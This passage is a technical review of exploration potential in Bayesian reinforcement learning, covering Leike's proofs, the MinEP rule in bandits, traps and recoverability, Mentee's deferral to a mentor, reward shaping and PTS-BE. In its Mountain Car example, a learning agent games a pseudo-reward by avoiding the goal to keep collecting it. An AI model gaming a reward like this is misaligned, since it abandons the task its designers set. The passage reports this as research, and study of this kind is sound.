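The first part of the proof considers the agent's error about the value of π∗(ν), the optimal policy for a candidate ν, when ν generates the history. Asymptotic optimality brings the value of π in ν close to the optimal value, V∗(ν, h). On-policy value convergence brings the agent's estimate for π close to the value of π in ν. Strong uniqueness brings the agent's estimates for π and π∗(ν) close to each other. The agent's expected error about π∗(ν) therefore goes to zero.

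Exploration potential also includes the agent's errors about candidates that did not generate the history. To deal with them, Leike compares expectations under μ and under the mixture. Since the mixture contains μ with weight w(μ), the expected exploration potential under μ is at most 1/w(μ) times its expectation under ξ. Bayes' rule then turns posterior weights back into prior weights, because w(ν|h) · ξ(h) = w(ν) · ν(h). The result is

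E_μ[EP(h)] ≤ (1/w(μ)) · Σ w(ν) · E_ν[|V∗(ν, h) − V̂(π∗(ν), h)|],

where E_ν is the expectation over histories that π produces in ν. Every expectation on the right goes to zero by the first part of the proof. The whole sum does too, because a finite number of candidates hold nearly all the prior weight and no error exceeds 1.

Leike's thesis uses the same calculation in its proof about Thompson sampling. There it shows that, whatever policy π the agent follows, the candidates' predictions under π come to agree with the mixture's, on a posterior-weighted average. This implies that

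Σ w(ν|h) · |V(π, ν, h) − V(π, ξ, h)|

goes to zero in mean. Exploration potential is the same sum with π∗(ν) in place of π. An agent gets the version for its own policy for free, however little it explores. Proposition 6 needs asymptotic optimality and strong uniqueness to carry the result over to policies that the agent may never have followed.

### Why ties matter

A two-armed bandit shows what goes wrong without strong uniqueness. In environment ν₁, both arms give an average reward of 0.5. In ν₂, arm 1 has the same reward distribution as in ν₁, but arm 2 gives an average reward of 0.3. The agent considers both environments equally likely and always pulls arm 1. Pulling arm 1 is optimal in both environments and never changes the agent's beliefs.

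Always pulling arm 2 is also optimal in ν₁. The agent estimates the value of this policy at 0.4, but its true value is 0.5. If the definition uses this policy as π∗(ν₁), exploration potential stays at 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.05 forever, even though the agent acts optimally from the start. If the definition uses the policy of always pulling arm 1 instead, exploration potential is zero. Leike's thesis calls the choice between tied actions irrelevant, which is true for the reward an agent collects but not for exploration potential.

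Always using the optimal policy about which the agent's error is smallest would fix this case, but it wouldn't help with near-ties. Suppose that arm 2 gives a reward of 0.5 + 0.1/t at step t in ν₁. Always pulling arm 2 is now the only optimal policy there, but the difference in value between it and always pulling arm 1 goes to zero. An agent that only pulls arm 1 is asymptotically optimal in both environments, and its exploration potential converges to 0.05.

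Strong uniqueness excludes both cases. It requires that whenever a policy's value in ν approaches the best achievable value, the agent's estimate for that policy also approaches its estimate for π∗(ν). Leike states that a unique optimal policy is always strongly unique if the environment has finitely many states, whether or not the agent observes them fully. If it does, there are finitely many combinations of state and action, so every wrong action loses at least some fixed amount of value. An agent that observes the state only partly has to act on its beliefs about the state, which can take infinitely many values. The loss from a wrong action could then become arbitrarily small without ever reaching zero, so this part of the claim needs a further argument, which is not in the paper.

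The assumption also excludes the class of all computable environments, which contains environments where every action gives the same reward. Exploration potential may still reach zero in that class, because larger classes can force an agent to explore more. If the example had a third candidate, in which arm 2 gives an average reward of 0.7, an asymptotically optimal agent would have to test arm 2, and from those pulls it would also learn whether the arm's average is 0.5 or 0.3.

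An agent may also explore more than it needs to. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with Inq, the mixture's forecasts become accurate for every plan of a fixed length, including plans Inq doesn't follow. By the averaging step above, Inq's exploration potential goes to zero even when there are ties.

### Other definitions

Leike's two variants of the definition change these results. The first uses the value V(π, ν, h) of the agent's own future policy π, which makes it the agent's average shortfall, weighted by its beliefs. It goes to zero if and only if the agent's actions become optimal, without requiring a separate switch to the greedy policy or an assumption about ties. But it no longer measures only exploration. For the agent that alternates between A and B after learning that B gives a reward of 1, it stays near 0.25, although there is nothing left to learn. Replacing π with g gives the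 expected greedy loss, which also avoids this variant's circularity.

The second variant uses V̂(g, h), the agent's highest estimate for any policy. Leike takes this idea from *Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 1999), which calculates how much an agent would gain on average from learning the true long-run value of a single action. The information is useful only if it would change the agent's choice, either because another action proves better than the current favourite or because the favourite proves worse than the runner-up. The agent adds this expected gain to its estimate for each action and picks the action with the highest total. Dearden and colleagues estimate these quantities by sampling environments from the posterior and solving each one, much as Leike later suggested for exploration potential.

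Leike notes that, with this variant, Proposition 6 also requires the agent's policy to converge to the greedy policy, meaning that the agent's value estimates for the two policies approach each other. For a Bayesian mixture, this follows from asymptotic optimality. The difference V(g, ξ, h) − V(π, ξ, h) is at most the agent's average shortfall, Σ w(ν|h) · [V∗(ν, h) − V(π, ν, h)], which goes to zero in mean by the averaging step. So for Bayesian agents, both directions hold for the variant, and ties no longer matter. The same is true of the expected greedy loss.

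The three measures differ even in simple bandits:

| What the agent believes | Exploration potential | Variant with the highest estimate | Expected greedy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pays 0.5; B pays 1 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 (γ below 8/9) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A pays 0.5; B pays 0.6 or 0.8, equally likely | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Arm 1 pays 0.5; arm 2 pays 0.5 or 0.3, equally likely (arm 2 used in the tie) | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

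Exploration potential has a practical advantage over the other two measures because it requires only the optimal policy for each candidate, which may be easy to find if every candidate has only a few observable states. The others require the value of g, and to find g the agent has to plan for everything it might learn along the way. The mixture's predictions depend on the whole history, even when every candidate's next state depends only on its current state and the agent's action.

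## Choosing actions by exploration potential: bandit results and traps

An agent can use exploration potential to choose its actions as well as to judge when it has explored enough. Leike's rule for this, MinEP, takes the action with the lowest expected exploration potential one step later. At each step, the agent

1. lists the observations and rewards that could follow each action, with their probabilities under the mixture ξ;
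2. updates its posterior as if each of these outcomes had happened, and computes the resulting exploration potential;
3. averages the results for each action, weighted by probability;
4. takes the action with the lowest average, updates its posterior on what actually happens, and starts again.

In the earlier example with arms A, B and C, MinEP pulls B, the only arm that lowers exploration potential. After that, exploration potential is 0 whatever the agent does, so MinEP rates all three arms equally, even if B has just given a reward of 1. MinEP uses reward only as information, so it collects high reward only where the rewarding actions are also the informative ones.

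### Results in a four-armed bandit

Leike compared MinEP with other algorithms in a Bernoulli bandit whose four arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. In this setting, exploration potential is the average distance, under the posterior, between the best arm's true mean and the agent's estimate of it. The other algorithms were Thompson sampling, ε-greedy, round robin (pulling the arms in rotation) and two methods based on upper confidence bounds, UCB1 and Tor Lattimore's optimally confident UCB. UCB1 pulls the arm whose average reward plus a bonus for uncertainty is highest. Optimally confident UCB refines the bonus and uses the total number of steps in the experiment.

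MinEP unsurprisingly explored the most by this measure. Optimally confident UCB stopped exploring around step 700 because it takes into account how much time is left. Thompson sampling, round robin and ε-greedy kept exploring, though ε-greedy did so less effectively.

Leike compares the curves with a line proportional to t^(−1/2), which he gives as the optimal long-run rate. The rate makes sense because an agent that is almost sure which arm is best is still uncertain about that arm's mean, and its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pulls. For an arm with mean 0.6, the error is about 0.39/√n after n pulls, or 0.004 after 10,000. Round robin gives the best arm a quarter of the pulls, which doubles the error to 0.008. But it also loses an average of 0.125 in reward per step, or 1,250 over 10,000 steps. Two algorithms can therefore have similar exploration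 potential and very different regret.

The curves change slope between about steps 20 and 80. Leike attributes this to the time the agent needs to tell the first two arms apart reliably. That estimate seems optimistic, because even if all 80 pulls went to those two arms, the worse one would still look better about 18% of the time. Reducing that to 5% takes roughly 130 pulls of each arm.

Always pulling the best arm gives zero regret but hardly reduces exploration potential. Suppose there are four arms and the agent starts with a uniform prior over each arm's mean. It estimates every mean at 0.5, while the highest of the four is 0.8 on average. Exploration potential starts at 0.31. After endless pulls of the first arm, the agent knows its mean is 0.6, but each other arm still has a 40% chance of being better, so there is a 78% chance that at least one of them is. Exploration potential falls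 only to about 0.26.

After 10,000 steps, MinEP had lower regret than UCB1 but higher regret than Thompson sampling and optimally confident UCB. It does fairly well because once one arm is clearly ahead, most of the remaining error concerns that arm, so pulling it provides both reward and information. Leike wrote in the second version of the paper that the experiments suggested MinEP achieves optimal asymptotic regret rates, but the third version omits this remark. Running one bandit for 10,000 steps could hardly establish an asymptotic rate, which describes how regret grows as the number of steps increases without limit.

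### Why the bandit results don't carry over

Leike says that MinEP is generally not a good way to collect reward in more complex environments, such as Markov decision processes, but doesn't explain why. One cause is that MinEP looks only one step ahead.

Suppose an agent can collect a reward of 0.1 per step wherever it is, or walk to a machine three steps away, earning nothing on the way. The machine always gives 1 per step or always gives 0, with equal probability, and the agent can only find out which by using it. With γ = 0.9, going to a good machine k steps away is worth 0.9^k. The agent estimates this policy's value at half of that, so exploration potential is 0.25 · 0.9^k, which is 0.18 for k = 3. A step towards the machine raises it to 0.20, and a step away lowers it to 0.16, so MinEP keeps walking away. At 22 steps from the machine, even a good machine is no longer worth the walk,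 so exploration potential falls to 0 although the agent has learned nothing.

An agent that looked four steps ahead would find that walking to the machine and using it also reduces exploration potential to 0. But even with a longer look-ahead, an agent can reduce exploration potential by putting the reward out of reach instead of learning more, because exploration potential measures errors about the reward the agent can still reach.

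### Traps

A trap is a situation from which no later action can recover the lost reward. Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.5, and arm B gives a reward of 1 with a probability that is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. The agent also has an action D that it knows will permanently end all reward.

Exploration potential starts at 0.5 · (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.2. One pull of B makes the agent 90% sure of B's type and lowers exploration potential to 0.072, whatever the result. After D, the agent knows that every policy has a value of 0 in every candidate environment, so its value estimates have no error. Exploration potential is therefore 0, and MinEP chooses D. An agent that maximised information gain would not make this mistake, because a pull of B yields 0.53 bits and D yields none.

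The bounds on the greedy policy's loss still hold after D, because they compare that policy with the best one from the current history onwards. If the agent can't gain any more reward, it loses nothing by acting greedily.

Some traps are unavoidable. In an example from Hutter that Leike restates in his thesis, one of two actions leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever, and the other leads to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. If the agent doesn't know which is which and considers both possibilities equally likely, exploration potential starts at 0.5 and drops to 0 after either action. An agent that always begins with the same action has a regret of m after m steps in one of the two environments and no regret in the other. No learning rule can avoid this, because the agent gets its first evidence only after making an irreversible choice.

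Leike warns that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no reason to avoid traps. Once the agent is caught, all actions are equally bad and therefore all optimal. To be asymptotically optimal, it even has to enter traps deliberately, because any of them might contain a large reward. Leike credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the formulation that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal.

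Stronger guarantees require an assumption about the environment, which Leike calls recoverability. Suppose one agent follows the optimal policy until time t, another follows the worst possible policy until then, and both act optimally afterward. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected values at time t goes to zero as t grows. In the heaven-and-hell example, this difference stays at 1.

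Any agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret if the environment is recoverable, the discount weights are always positive and never increase, and the effective horizon grows more slowly than t. Sublinear regret means that the agent's average loss per step goes to zero. Under these conditions, Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret, and so does an agent that reduces its exploration potential to zero while phasing in the greedy policy.

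Geometric discounting meets the conditions on the weights but makes recoverability hard to satisfy. Suppose recovering from a mistake takes ten steps without reward. With γ = 0.9, those steps carry 65% of the remaining discount weight, however late the mistake happens. Leike suggests weights of e^(−√t)/√t instead, which make the agent gradually more far-sighted. The same ten steps then carry about 5% of the remaining weight at step 10,000 and 0.5% at step 1,000,000.

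### What asymptotically optimal agents have to try

A year after introducing Inq, Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved theorems that make the warning about traps precise, in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020). The theorems apply to agents that are asymptotically optimal in the class of all environments with computable probabilities. They also require the No Heaven Assumption, which is that the agent's value in the true environment doesn't approach 1, the highest possible value.

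The paper's main result is that, with probability 1, every event either happens or stops being accessible to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent. An event remains accessible if some recognisable situation recurs infinitely often from which following a fixed computable policy for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed positive probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", the paper's term for no longer having such opportunities to destroy itself.

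The proof shows that the agent has to try everything again and again. Suppose it tried some course of action only a hundred times, although the opportunity kept recurring. The class contains an environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the hundred-and-first attempt and then gives maximal reward forever. The agent would never discover that reward and would keep falling short of the best achievable value, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal there. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving a thousand attempts is at most about 1 in 23,000, and its chance of surviving endless attempts is zero.

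For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the theorem covers only opportunities that recur in a positive fraction of all steps. Neither theorem covers optimality in mean, the form Leike uses for exploration potential, but under the same assumptions the argument also applies to it for an action that could destroy the agent with some fixed probability at every step. If the agent had a positive chance of giving up that action for good, its expected shortfall would not go to zero in the environment that rewards one more attempt. An agent that achieves optimality in mean by driving exploration potential to zero therefore faces the same danger.

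Cohen and colleagues accordingly find it reasonable that AIXI may stop exploring. They also list ways to make exploration safer. An agent can

- penalise risk as well as maximising expected reward,
- copy an expert or ask for help,
- explore in a simulation,
- take only actions that it can probably reverse.

Their own proposal, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human. It hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so, and follows the Bayes-optimal policy the rest of the time. If its horizon is bounded and its beliefs give positive weight to both the true environment and the mentor's actual policy, the probability of handing over control goes to zero. Mentee also does at least as well as the mentor in the long run. This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, since the mentor may be poor. Mentee is also not safe overall, because it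 can still enter a trap by mistake while exploiting.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps that, once entered, gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor itself, and it handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

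### Estimating exploration potential from samples

Grid worlds also show why exploration potential is hard to compute exactly. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a 2017 survey by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, points out that a 6-by-6 grid with only two kinds of tile has about 70 billion possible layouts. If the agent knows everything except the location of one reward dispenser, only 36 candidates remain. Computing exploration potential then takes 36 planning problems and 1,296 policy evaluations. The survey covers AIXI, agents that seek knowledge, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and an agent that acts on the simplest plausible hypothesis, but not MinEP.

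For large classes of environments, Leike hoped that a few randomly generated ones would be enough to estimate exploration potential, because other researchers had recently approximated information gain in neural networks.

Estimating exploration potential from sampled environments can give too low a value. In the earlier example where one of ten arms pays 1, exploration potential is 0.9. If the agent draws five environments from its posterior and uses the same five to estimate each policy's value, its estimate of exploration potential averages 0.72, because each environment makes up a fifth of the value estimate for its own optimal policy. With one sampled environment, the result is always 0. Leaving each environment out of the value estimate for its own optimal policy removes the bias in this example.

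Unlikely environments are a harder problem. If an unknown action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0, five draws all miss the good case 77% of the time. The estimate is then 0, and the agent has no reason to try the action.

### Valuing the agent's situation

Two approaches from 2025 address weaknesses of MinEP without using exploration potential. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) treats learning as a planning problem in which the agent's state includes everything it has observed so far. It divides the value of a state into the value of opportunity, which is what the agent's physical situation would be worth under its initial beliefs, and the value of information, which is what its observations have added.

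This avoids MinEP's mistake with action D. With γ = 0.9, the agent's situation is worth 0.66 at the start if it acts Bayes-optimally. After the agent pulls B, the value of opportunity is still 0.66 and the value of information is 0.02 on average, whereas both are 0 after D.

Lidayan and colleagues use this to analyse pseudo-rewards, which designers add to the real reward to guide learning. An agent may pursue a poorly chosen pseudo-reward and neglect the real task. To prevent this, they give every history h a score φ(h), called a potential, and add γφ(new history) − φ(old history) to the reward at each step. They prove that pseudo-rewards of this form never change which learning strategy is Bayes-optimal, and that no other form guarantees this in all cases.

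In one experiment, a program learned a strategy for ten pulls of a two-armed bandit whose arms gave rewards with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. At first it explored too much. It learned faster, and still found the optimal strategy, when the potential was the number of times it had pulled whichever arm rewarded it first. When it received that number directly as a reward, it stuck with that arm even if the other was better.

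In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to build up momentum to reach a goal on a hill. When Lidayan and colleagues gave the car a pseudo-reward for its distance from the bottom, it learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the pseudo-reward. A potential based on the greatest distance so far helped it reach the goal sooner.

By their theorem, an agent could use minus its exploration potential as φ, and the pseudo-reward for entering a trap wouldn't change which strategy is best. But the best strategy would still be the Bayes-optimal one, which may stop exploring too early. This kind of shaping can speed up learning but can't supply the extra exploration that asymptotic optimality requires.

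Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, address MinEP's short look-ahead. Their method, PTS-BE, learns a model of the environment, uses it to simulate many steps ahead, and trains a policy on these simulations to maximise reward plus a bonus for expected information gain. They prove that under certain statistical conditions this bonus goes to zero as the agent learns, even in a noisy environment. A bonus for prediction error can persist there because random outcomes remain unpredictable.

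In a noisy version of Mountain Car, PTS-BE reached the goal within 1,000 steps in 17 of 20 runs with constant noise, and in 18 of 20 when the noise varied with the car's position and speed. When a bonus for unpredictable outcomes replaced its information bonus, it succeeded in 10 and 8 runs, respectively. An agent that received the information bonus but didn't plan with a model never reached the goal under constant noise.

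Caron and colleagues also compared the components in four mazes where the only reward was at the goal. Planning helped little without the bonus, and combining the two worked best, especially in the harder mazes. In two further mazes, where a simulated four-legged robot had to learn to walk to the goal, only the combination succeeded. It requires more computation than simpler methods, so it is useful mainly when real experience is hard to obtain. Like information gain in general, the bonus rewards information that can't affect the choice of policy.
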